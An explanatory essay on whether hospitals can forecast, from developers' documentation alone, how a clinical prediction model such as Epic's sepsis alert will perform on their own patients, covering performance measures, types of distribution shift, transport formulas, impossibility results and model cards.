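# Can documentation alone let deployers predict whether an AI system will transfer to their setting?

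## What the deployer has to forecast, and from what information

Organisations often use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that someone else built and tested on other people's data. For example, a hospital can get a sepsis alert from the company that supplies its electronic records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The software scores every patient every few minutes and warns staff when a score passes a set level. The vendor provides a brief describing the data used to build the model, the tests it ran and the results, and the hospital has to decide whether to switch the alert on.

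Here the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system built elsewhere. The vendor's patients are the source population and the hospital's own patients are the target population. The system transfers if it performs about as well and as safely in the target population as the documents report for the source. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such systems without validating them internally. Epic Systems, a US records vendor, counted 731 hospitals running the second version of its sepsis model by August 2025.

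### The measures, on 1,000 patients

"Will it work here?" bundles several forecasts together, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's second model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They set the alert at a score of 25 out of 100, the level Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Scaled down to 1,000 patients, with each stay counted as one patient, their results come to roughly this:

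| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients with the outcome from patients without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, or c-statistic, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 33 patients with sepsis and 967 without in the table form 31,911 such pairs. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86, so the patient with sepsis scored higher in about 27,400 of them.

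The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is a serious limit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every risk from a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it is 4% and go without a biopsy.

That kind of error shows up in a model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives probabilities, the predicted risks of the 1,000 patients should add up to about 33. If they add up to 50, the model overestimates risk on average. The total can also be right because overestimates for some patients cancel out underestimates for others, so predictions should match outcomes at each level of risk. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about ten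 should develop sepsis. Epic's score is not a probability, so a hospital would have to convert scores into risks before checking it this way. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine a model for ovarian tumours that had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, although 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted.

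Ward staff see alerts, not these measures, and which alerts they see depends on the alert threshold. At a threshold of 25, the alert caught 20 of the 33 cases, a sensitivity of 62% in the unrounded data. It stayed off for 847 of the 967 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 87.6%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every correct one. The same threshold can also catch different shares of cases in different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, each running a version tuned to its own past records.

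Net benefit puts the 20 correct alerts and the 120 false ones on a single scale:

net benefit = correct alerts − false alerts × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk at which the hospital would want staff to act. If it accepts up to ten alerts to find one case, p is 10%, and a false alert counts one ninth as much as a caught case. The table then gives a score of 20 − 120/9, or 6.7 per 1,000 patients, which is as good as finding nearly seven cases with no false alerts. Leaving the alert off scores zero and alerting on everybody scores about −74, so the hospital should switch it on. If its nurses are stretched and will accept only five alerts per case, p is 20% and a false alert counts a quarter as much as a caught case. The score is then 20 − 30 = −10, and the hospital is better off without the alert, even though the model and the patients are the same. Partly for this reason, Van Calster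 and colleagues hold that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

All these figures also depend on what the evaluator counted. The AUROC of 0.86 uses one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, that is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. A hospital therefore needs the brief to state the unit of counting along with the AUROC.

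### Safety

A forecast of safety starts from the same table. The 13 missed patients may get antibiotics late, and the 120 false alerts take up staff time and make staff more likely to ignore later alerts. The totals can also hide groups for whom the alert works less well. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that using a model where it is less accurate may harm those patients. In the Boston data, the alert went off for about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it almost never gave a false alert, but it missed nearly two thirds of the sepsis cases.

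A deployer may also have to forecast how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had a third fewer patients by then but got 43% more alerts, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may well have been accurate, since the remaining patients were sicker. Either way, staff had more alerts to handle, and no brief written in 2019 could have given a figure for the increase.

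### How two hospitals can differ

The simplest difference is in case-mix, the distribution of patient characteristics in a population. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. Malignant tumours were more common at specialised cancer centres than at the others (26% of patients compared with 10%), and AUROCs were higher (0.90 to 0.95 compared with 0.85 to 0.93). The AUROC depends on case-mix because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank by risk.

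Covariate shift is a difference in case-mix alone, in which the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes but the chance of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, give the example of a model built on adults and then used on children. This is covariate shift only to the extent that a child and an adult with the same recorded values have the same risk, which is a strong assumption. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the assumption of an unchanged P(Y|X) from the definition, because an unmeasured factor can alter both the inputs and their link to the outcome.

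The change in the inputs is easy to detect. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* reports that classifiers trained to tell which hospital an intensive-care patient came from had an average AUROC of 0.94, where identical patient populations would have given 0.5. This check needs no outcome data, so it cannot show whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

If P(Y|X) changes, patients with the same inputs have different risks in the two places. This is an outcome-relationship shift, which many authors call concept shift. One happened over time with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted 5.6% mortality on average and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8%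 died. The patients' recorded risk factors had worsened, so if only the case-mix had changed, deaths should have risen too. They fell, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The AUROC showed no steady decline, and Van Calster and colleagues find that differences of place and time generally harm calibration more than discrimination. Using a model can also cause this kind of shift. If staff treat flagged patients early and prevent the outcome, the old predictions no longer fit.

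Hospitals also record the same information differently. In 19 hospitals that examined women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, because clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted. A model that takes hormonal therapy as an input would therefore get different values for the same woman depending on who examined her. More careful measurement doesn't solve this, and Van Calster and colleagues note that it can even make a model perform worse if the model was developed on less carefully measured data.

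Studies can also use the same name for an outcome but different criteria. The two 2026 studies of Epic's model both used the Sepsis-3 definition, but Wong and colleagues required a rise of two points on a full organ-failure score, while Tuttle and colleagues required two points on a shortened version. A hospital that compares its sepsis rate with the one in a brief has to check the criteria behind each rate as well as the name of the definition.

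### Generalisability and transportability

Researchers use two terms for how well a model performs in a new population. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) uses "generalisability" when the target population includes the development population as a non-random subset, and "transportability" when the two populations are separate. For a heart disease model built on adults in Manchester's hospitals, use in all UK hospitals is a question of generalisability, because the target patients include Manchester's, while use in general practice is a question of transportability. Collins and colleagues instead use "generalisability" to mean performance across several populations relevant to the model's use.

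A single hospital that contributed no data to the vendor is asking about transportability, the harder of the two questions, because none of the vendor's evidence comes from the hospital's patients. It is often unclear which question a published test addresses. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) read 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation, meaning a test of a finished model on data from another place or time. Only 55.6% specified the kind of transfer they tested. Another quarter were vague about it, and the rest only discussed external validation as something for later. Alpers and Westphal call the difference between the setting of the test and the setting of use the "validation gap", and group the possible differences into patients, clinical context and technical requirements.

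### What counts as documentation alone

A hospital needs to know something about itself to judge that gap, so "documentation alone" here means the developer's documents plus what the deployer already knows about its own setting, without running the model. A hospital knows roughly how old its patients are, how many develop sepsis and how fast its laboratory works, and it can learn a lot by combining such facts with the documents. For example, Epic advises against using its second model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. A hospital with a slow laboratory can infer from this that some of its sepsis patients will have no usable score before they fall ill. At the University of Michigan, this was true of 30% of sepsis patients.

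Beyond this, a deployer may have one of three larger amounts of information:

- Summary statistics exchanged between sites. The developer and the hospital share figures such as the averages and spreads of the inputs, and no patient's record leaves either place.
- Local records without outcomes. The hospital runs the model on its own patients and sees the scores and the number of alerts, but not which alerts were right. The COVID-19 alert counts were information of this sort.
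- Local records with outcomes. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the minimum: every input the model uses and the outcome, for each patient, with the inputs recorded as they would be at the moment of use.

### Direction, size and a minimum standard

Forecasts also differ in how specific they are. A hospital might forecast only that the PPV will be lower than in the brief, or it might forecast a figure, such as 8% instead of 14%. It might also forecast whether the PPV will meet a minimum standard, such as at least one correct alert in ten, which is usually what matters when deciding whether to switch the system on.

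The age groups in Tuttle and colleagues' data allow a small test of such a forecast. A hospital that treats only patients over 69 might know the overall sensitivity and specificity from the table, 62% and 87.6%, and that 7% of its own patients develop sepsis. It would then expect 43 correct alerts and 115 false ones per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 27%. That is nearly double the overall figure, because sepsis is more common in this group. The actual PPV was 13.7%, about half the forecast and slightly below the overall figure, because specificity among older patients was only 67.8%. For patients under 34, with a sepsis rate of 0.7%, the same calculation gives a PPV of 3%. The actual figure was 23%, though from only 54 cases of sepsis. If the hospital required at least one in ten alerts to be correct, the forecast for older patients would still lead to the right decision, but the forecast for younger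 patients would lead it to reject an alert that met its standard.

A developer with results from many sites can improve on a single figure by giving a prediction interval, the range in which the result at one new site should fall. Van Calster and colleagues give these intervals for a model of COVID-19 deaths tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, and the 95% interval for a new site ran from 0.63 to 0.87. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for every one the model predicted, so it tended to overestimate, but the interval for that ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model could therefore predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or little more than half as many, and the hospital could not have known from the 24 tests whether the predictions would be too high or too low.

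## The conditions under which a forecast is possible

A hospital that has not yet run a model can still calculate how well it will perform there if the hospital has enough other information and two conditions hold. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) derives the calculation for an analyst who has full records from the source population, including outcomes, and the target patients' inputs but not their outcomes. This is far more information than a vendor's brief contains.

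The two conditions are:

- No outcome-relationship shift. For every set of inputs x that occurs in the target, P(Y|X=x) is the same in both places. Once the analyst knows a patient's inputs, learning which hospital the patient is in adds nothing to the forecast of the outcome.
- Overlap, which statisticians call positivity. Every set of inputs that occurs in the target can also occur in the source. A developer who tested a model only on adults has no errors to report for children.

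The calculation works for a badly built model as well as for a good one, because it carries over the model's errors.

### From source error to target error

A toy sepsis model has a single input, a blood marker. It predicts a risk of 20% for patients who have the marker and 5% for those who don't, and both figures are correct in the source setting. One way to score its predictions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0. A lower score is better. A patient with the marker scores 0.64 if sepsis develops, which happens 20% of the time, and 0.04 otherwise, so the average for these patients is 0.16. For patients without the marker, the average is 0.0475.

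The hospital wants the average error over its own patients, and the derivation takes three steps:

1. Group the target patients by their inputs. The overall error is the average error in each group, weighted by the group's share of patients: target error = Σ P_target(x) × (average error at x in the target).
2. The average error at x in the target depends on outcomes that nobody has. But the model gives the same prediction to everyone with inputs x, wherever they are. If there is no outcome-relationship shift, their outcomes also have the same distribution in both places, so the average error at x must be the same too.
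3. Replace the unknown average with the one from the source: target error = Σ P_target(x) × (average error at x in the source). Overlap ensures that the source has patients at every x, so there is always an average to use.

Suppose half of the source patients have the marker, but 60% of the target patients do. The source error is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or 0.104. The target error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.0475, or 0.115. The hospital can therefore work out, without any outcome data of its own, that it should expect slightly worse predictions than the developer reported.

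Grouping stops being practical when a model has many inputs, because hardly any two patients share all of them. Steingrimsson and colleagues therefore give a second form of the formula, which weights each source patient by

weight at x = P(target|x) / P(source|x)

This is the odds that a record with inputs x, picked from the pooled records of both places, comes from the target. The method is called inverse-odds weighting because these odds are the inverse of the odds that the record comes from the source. With 1,000 patients from each place, 600 target patients and 500 source patients have the marker, so each source patient with the marker gets a weight of 600/500, or 1.2. Each source patient without the marker gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. The analyst adds up the weighted errors of the source patients and divides by the number of target patients, which gives (500 × 1.2 × 0.16 + 500 ×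 0.8 × 0.0475) / 1,000 = 0.115 again.

Both forms work for any measure that averages a score over patients, including net benefit. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it needs a separate derivation based on the same idea.

### Prediction error modifiers

The error rose in the example because outcomes are harder to predict for patients with the marker, and the target has more of these patients. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such a variable a prediction error modifier, meaning that the size of a model's error varies with it. If two hospitals differ in a prediction error modifier, performance changes even if the model is perfect. Differences in other variables don't make a forecast less accurate as long as there is no outcome-relationship shift.

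The change can be large. The same team ran a simulation in which outcomes varied more at higher values of the single input, and the target had more patients with high values. In each of 10,000 runs, they fitted a model of the correct form. Its average squared error was 45.8 in the target, but the estimate from the source test data was 22.5. Inverse-odds weighting raised that estimate to 45.8.

Because age was a prediction error modifier for the Boston sepsis alert, the overall figures gave the wrong forecast for a hospital with only older patients. Those patients were part of the Boston data, so there was no outcome-relationship shift, and a brief that gave sensitivity and specificity by age would have led to the right PPV.

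For some outcomes, a forecast requires more than the same average at each set of inputs in the source and target settings. Suppose a model predicts a five-day stay for a certain kind of patient. At the source, half of these patients stay four days and half stay six. At the target, half stay one day and half stay nine. The prediction is right on average in both places, but its mean squared error is 1 at the source and 16 at the target. This problem does not arise for a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, because the average is the risk, which determines the whole distribution.

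### What the calculation needs and documents lack

To use the formula, a hospital needs three things, and the developer's documents normally supply none of them in full:

- The model's error at each set of inputs in the source. A brief typically gives one overall figure and perhaps a few subgroups. A complete table is out of the question for most models, since even 20 yes-or-no inputs can combine in more than a million ways. The developer would have to share patient records, or a formula that estimates the error from the inputs.
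- The distribution of inputs in the target. Only the hospital can supply this, and averages are not enough. If 60% of its patients are over 70 and 30% have kidney disease, the share with both could be anything from zero to 30%.
- The absence of outcome-relationship shift. This is partly a fact about outcomes in the target, so a developer could publish every record it has and still leave the question open.

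Overlap is easier to deal with. A hospital can compare its patients with the inclusion criteria in the brief and exclude the kinds of patients on whom the developer never tested the system. But if the system takes many inputs, the hospital can't check every combination.

A forecast requires more information if the model leaves out an important variable. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that ruling out an outcome-relationship shift may take far more variables than the model uses as inputs. Suppose patients with the same inputs have different risks because some are frailer. The formula can still work, but only if the developer also breaks down the errors by frailty, which it can't do if it never recorded frailty.

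### Marking where two sites differ

Few people could look at a list of 20 inputs and judge whether P(Y|X) is the same in two hospitals. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed selection diagrams, which break this judgement into smaller ones. The analyst starts with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, then adds a square for each way in which the two sites differ and draws an arrow from it to the variable it affects directly. An arrow from a square to age means that the distribution of age may differ between the sites. If no square points to a variable, that variable responds to its causes in the same way at both sites. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar notation.

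The outcome relationship carries over if the model's inputs block every path between the squares and the outcome. For example, using age as an input blocks the path square → age → sepsis, because the site affects sepsis only through age. But if two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and using that variable as an input opens it.

For a sepsis model that uses age and recorded heart rate, a simple graph is:

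age → sepsis → true heart rate → recorded heart rate

Four differences between the developer's hospital and the target then have different consequences:

- The target has older patients. The square points to age, and the model uses age, so the path to sepsis is blocked. This is covariate shift, and the formula works.
- The target has monitors that read too high. The square points to recorded heart rate, where its arrow meets the one from true heart rate. The model uses recorded heart rate, so the path is open. A reading of 110 now goes with a lower risk of sepsis than it did at the source.
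- The target has frailer patients, and frailty is not an input. The graph needs a new arrow from frailty to sepsis and a square pointing to frailty. Nothing blocks this path. A difference in the patients alone can therefore produce an outcome-relationship shift, if the inputs don't capture it.
- The target gives antibiotics earlier and so prevents some cases. The square points straight to sepsis, and no choice among these inputs can block it.

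Butler and colleagues open with an invented case of the second kind, in which two hospitals use different monitors. Investigators see that the inputs differ. From the inputs alone, this looks like an ordinary difference in case-mix, so they reweight the data, with little effect on performance. They later discover that the monitors differ and that the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

An arrow can also appear in an unexpected place. In another of their examples, a model predicts lung cancer partly from weight loss, and health services then widen screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked. Doctors find some cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. The policy has changed what weight loss indicates about cancer without changing who has the disease, so the old predictions no longer fit.

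A diagram is a set of assumptions, and the analyst makes the strongest ones by leaving arrows out. Each missing arrow is a claim that the sites do not differ at that point. If one analyst draws an arrow from a square to sepsis and another leaves it out, both diagrams could fit everything in the brief and all the hospital's inputs, and only outcomes from the target could show which is right.

The exercise still helps, because it turns an abstract condition into questions that staff can answer. They know which monitors they use, how soon they give antibiotics and which criteria for sepsis they apply. If the brief gives the developer's answers to the same questions, the hospital can compare the two sets. Few developers seem to work this way. Ploddi and colleagues write that modellers rarely use selection diagrams and similar causal methods, perhaps because they don't know about them.

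### Same documents, same inputs, different performance

Two hospitals, A and B, receive the same brief for the toy model. In both, as in the source, half of the patients have the marker. At hospital A the risks are as the model predicts, 20% with the marker and 5% without. At hospital B they are 8% and 6%. If both hospitals raise an alert for every patient with the marker, the results per 1,000 patients are:

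| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 500 | 500 |
| Sepsis cases predicted | 125 | 125 |
| Sepsis cases that occur | 125 | 70 |
| Cases with the marker (correct alerts) | 100 | 40 |
| False alerts | 400 | 460 |
| PPV | 20% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 57% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 56 | −11 |

The AUROC follows from the counts. At hospital A, 80% of patients with sepsis have the marker, against 46% of the others (400 of 875). In a random pair of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis has the higher score 43% of the time, and their scores are equal 47% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.67. At hospital B, 57% of patients with sepsis have the marker, against 49% of the others, and the same calculation gives 0.54, which is close to guessing.

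Both hospitals have the same brief and inputs, so any method that uses only these must produce the same forecast for both. The correct decision is to switch the alert on at A and leave it off at B, so the method's recommendation will be wrong for one of them.

The Brier score can also mislead. It is lower, and therefore better, at B (0.072) than at A (0.104) because sepsis is rarer at B, and rare outcomes are easy to predict on average. Telling every patient at B that their risk is 7% would score 0.065, which is better than the model's score there.

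### Impossibility results

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, consider an analyst who has perfect knowledge of the source distribution, P(X,Y), and of the target's input distribution, P(X). They prove that the analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions made, fixes P(Y|X) in the target. Forecasting any given model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the target.

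Assuming no outcome-relationship shift is one way to fix P(Y|X). Another common assumption is label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less frequent but looks the same when it occurs, so that P(X|Y) stays constant. The two assumptions can lead to very different forecasts from the same data. In the earlier hospital, 60% of patients have the marker. With no outcome-relationship shift, 14% of its patients develop sepsis, and an alert on the marker has a PPV of 20%. Under label shift, 80% of patients with sepsis and 46% of the others have the marker, as in the source. For 60% of all patients to have it, 42% must develop sepsis, which makes the PPV 56%.

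Garg and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that no single method can be right under both assumptions. A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate could easily tell 14% from 42%. But that rate comes from outcomes in the target setting, and knowing it helps to choose between the two assumptions only if one of them is true.

An older result concerns building a model instead of forecasting the accuracy of a finished one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a developer who has outcomes from the source but only inputs from the target, and who wants a model that works in the target. They examine three assumptions that might make this possible:

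- there is no outcome-relationship shift;
- the inputs have similar distributions in both places;
- some model of the chosen type works well in both places.

A forecast is possible when the two settings have similar inputs and a single model works in both. If only one of these conditions holds, a forecast is not guaranteed even when inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both settings. For any learning method, there is then a target setting where, at least half of the time, the resulting model is wrong on about half the cases or more.

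Ben-David and colleagues construct an example of how this can happen. Suppose that every source patient has an odd-numbered reading and stays healthy, while every target patient has an even-numbered reading and falls ill. The readings cover the same range in both places. No reading goes with different outcomes in the two places, so technically there is no outcome-relationship shift, but a model built on the source will be wrong about almost everybody in the target. The example breaks the overlap condition, but they note that giving the missing readings a very small probability would satisfy the condition without correcting the model's errors. A developer's sample would probably contain none of those rare patients. Overlap in principle therefore helps little unless the source data contain enough patients of each kind.

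The 2010 theorems matter most when a vendor offers to tune a model to a hospital's patients without seeing their outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues describe two cases with the same source data and the same target inputs. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target cuts the model's error from 100% to almost zero in one case and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Without the patients' outcomes, the vendor could not tell which case it was in.

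### How often the outcome relationship shifts

These proofs show that a forecast can fail, but they would matter less if the relationship between inputs and outcomes were nearly always stable. The best-known count comes from the WhyShift study, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), which trained models on US census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. It split each loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relationship between inputs and outcomes. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 source-target pairs, and in about 80% of these the changed relationship was the main cause. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and again finds that this kind of shift is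 the most common.

The researchers examined seven of the original comparisons more closely. Six were natural, such as testing a model of taxi journey times in Bogotá after training it in New York, and in five of these the outcome relationship accounted for more of the loss than the inputs did. The inputs dominated by a wide margin only in the seventh comparison, which the researchers had created artificially by changing the proportions of younger and older people.

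A missing variable can also make a model transfer poorly. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year did much worse in Puerto Rico, especially for graduates in business and education jobs. The researchers suspected language, since Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico and the model had no information about anyone's English. When they added a variable for English proficiency, which blocked an open path in the terms of the diagrams, much of the loss disappeared. The same variable made no real difference when the target was South Dakota, so adding it doesn't guarantee that the model will transfer to other places.

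The 80% figure describes only pairs in which accuracy had already fallen sharply, so it is not the chance that a new site will have a shifted outcome relationship. None of the data were clinical, and some datasets had very few inputs (nine for income and seven for taxi journeys), so many differences may have gone unmeasured. A hospital model with dozens of laboratory values may do better, although EuroSCORE shows that an outcome relationship can also drift in medicine.

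Other studies support this less conclusively. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 prediction tasks, some of them in healthcare, and reports that performance fell most where the distribution of outcomes had changed most. This finding doesn't separate a different case-mix from a different outcome relationship, because either can change how common an outcome is. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that reweighting for different inputs or outcome rates recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes made things worse. It attributes this to samples that were probably too small for reweighting to work well. If so, some of the unrecovered loss may also have come from differences in case-mix. Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare, shifts in several parts of the data at once are more common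 than not, but they give no count.

### Putting bounds on the assumption

A hospital doesn't have to choose between assuming no outcome-relationship shift and giving up. It can ask how large a shift would have to be to change its decision. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, provide a way to do this, called an exponential tilt. For a yes-or-no outcome, it multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor for every patient:

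odds in the target at x = e^η × odds in the source at x

If η is zero, there is no shift. If η is positive, target patients have a higher risk than source patients with the same inputs. The analyst calculates the target error for a range of values of η and sees how much the error varies.

The analyst can't estimate η from the data, so a sensible range for it has to come from somewhere else. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest starting from the overall outcome rate in the target, which people often know roughly. For each plausible rate, the analyst finds the η that makes the target patients' average risk equal to that rate.

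They test this on a study of coronary artery disease. The source was 430 patients who had surgery after declining to join a randomised trial, and the target was 337 patients who had surgery within the trial. The model predicted death within ten years, and 18.6% of the patients outside the trial died in that time. The team assumed that the target's death rate lay between half and double this figure (9.3% to 37.2%), which gave an estimated Brier score between 0.11 and 0.27. Giving every patient a risk of 50% would score 0.25, so the range runs from a fairly low error to one worse than an uninformative prediction. A hospital that knew its death rate more precisely would get a narrower range.

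This method can lead to the wrong decision even when a hospital knows its sepsis rate exactly. Suppose hospital B knows that 7% of its patients develop sepsis, whereas the model predicts 12.5%. A tilt that lowers the average to 7% roughly halves every patient's odds. The risks become 11.4% with the marker and 2.6% without it, so the forecast is a PPV of 11.4% and a net benefit of about 8 per 1,000, and the hospital would switch the alert on. The actual PPV is 8% and the net benefit is −11 per 1,000. The forecast is wrong because the tilt changes all patients' odds by the same factor, while the odds at B are about two thirds lower than in the brief for patients with the marker and a fifth higher for those without it.

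Hospital B can use its sepsis rate to set an upper limit on the PPV without assuming a tilt. Among 1,000 patients, 500 have the marker and 70 develop sepsis. Even if all 70 have the marker, only 14% of the alerts can be correct. If B and the developer define sepsis in the same way, B therefore knows before running the model that the PPV will be lower than the 20% in the brief. It can't tell whether the PPV will reach a minimum standard of one correct alert in ten.

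## Reading the documents and finding what they omit

Hospital B could not have ruled out a PPV of 20% from a vaguer brief, and a fuller one might have let it decide whether to switch the alert on. How much a deployer can predict from documentation therefore depends on what developers write down.

### Model cards, briefs and papers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every trained model should come with a model card, a short document on its intended use, its test data and its error rates for different groups of people. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a similar document for data, based on the sheets of operating characteristics that electronics manufacturers supply with each component. A datasheet covers who collected a dataset and why, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it,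 and which uses they advise against. A deployer trying to predict transfer can use the datasheet to learn about the source population and the model card to see how the model performed on it.

Hospitals often get a vendor brief instead of a model card. Epic, for example, writes one for each of its predictive models. A brief contains much of the same information but is written for customers.

Some models also have a paper in a medical journal. The current standard for such papers is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Under this standard, authors should provide the full model, as a formula or code, so that others can run it. They should also compare the important inputs and the outcome in the test data with those in the development data. If they examined how performance varied between hospitals, they should report that too. A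 study that never examined this variation can still satisfy the checklist, but a deployer can't learn from it how much performance differs between hospitals.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership of health systems and technology companies, designed an "applied model card" for healthcare. The developer fills in the intended use, the target patients, known risks and biases, the development data and the plans for maintenance. Test results are grouped under usefulness, fairness and safety, each with a description of the test and its data. According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), CHAI has introduced the card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente.

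### One card, field by field

Mitchell and colleagues' paper includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Smile detection has little to do with sepsis, but the card is short and discloses its gaps, and a clinical card has much the same fields. Suppose a care home company wants to use the model to select photographs of smiling residents to send to their families.

| Field | What the card contains | Part of the forecast |
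|---|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network from 2018, version 1 | Whether the results belong to the version on offer |
| Intended use | Finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people, cartoon effects; mainly for younger users; unsuitable for detecting emotion | Case-mix, outcome definition |
| Factors | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity may matter; the tests cover gender and age | Input recording, error by subgroup |
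| Metrics | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with confidence intervals | Errors at the chosen threshold |
| Training and test data | Separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs | Case-mix, site-to-site variation |
| Results | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together | Error by subgroup |
| Ethical considerations | The people in the photographs are public figures | None directly |
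| Caveats | No data on race or skin type; a better test set would record camera and lighting | Input recording, untested groups |

The case-mix is clearly different, since the source population is celebrities and most of the residents are over 80. The card gives results by age, but only for "young" and "old", and annotators sorted people into these groups by looking at their pictures. An "old" celebrity could easily be 55, so the company can't tell how well the results for "old" people apply to its residents.

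The subgroup results are still the most useful field. The model's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, so the company should expect more mistakes in pictures of its male residents. It can forecast how many by combining the card's false positive and false negative rates with the share of its own photographs that show a smile.

The company can use the results only if the outcome they measure fits its purpose. Annotators labelled smiles by physical appearance, which is fine for choosing photographs. If the company wanted to monitor residents' moods instead, the published error rates would be for a different task, and the card warns against this use.

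The card lists the right factors for input recording but gives no results for them. Care staff probably take photographs indoors on their phones, while professionals take many celebrity photographs. The company knows that this difference could matter but can't quantify its effect.

The card does not report site-to-site variation. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so there is in effect only one site, and nobody can calculate a prediction interval from one result. The card also omits calibration figures. All four error rates are for a threshold of 0.5, so a company that preferred a stricter threshold would have to run its own test.

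### How complete the documents are

Few commercial documents are as open about their gaps. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined the items from 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220, after merging duplicates. Reviewers independently checked the documents for Epic's 12 most commonly used models against this list. They agreed on 76% of their judgements and resolved the rest afterwards. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 31% to 47%.

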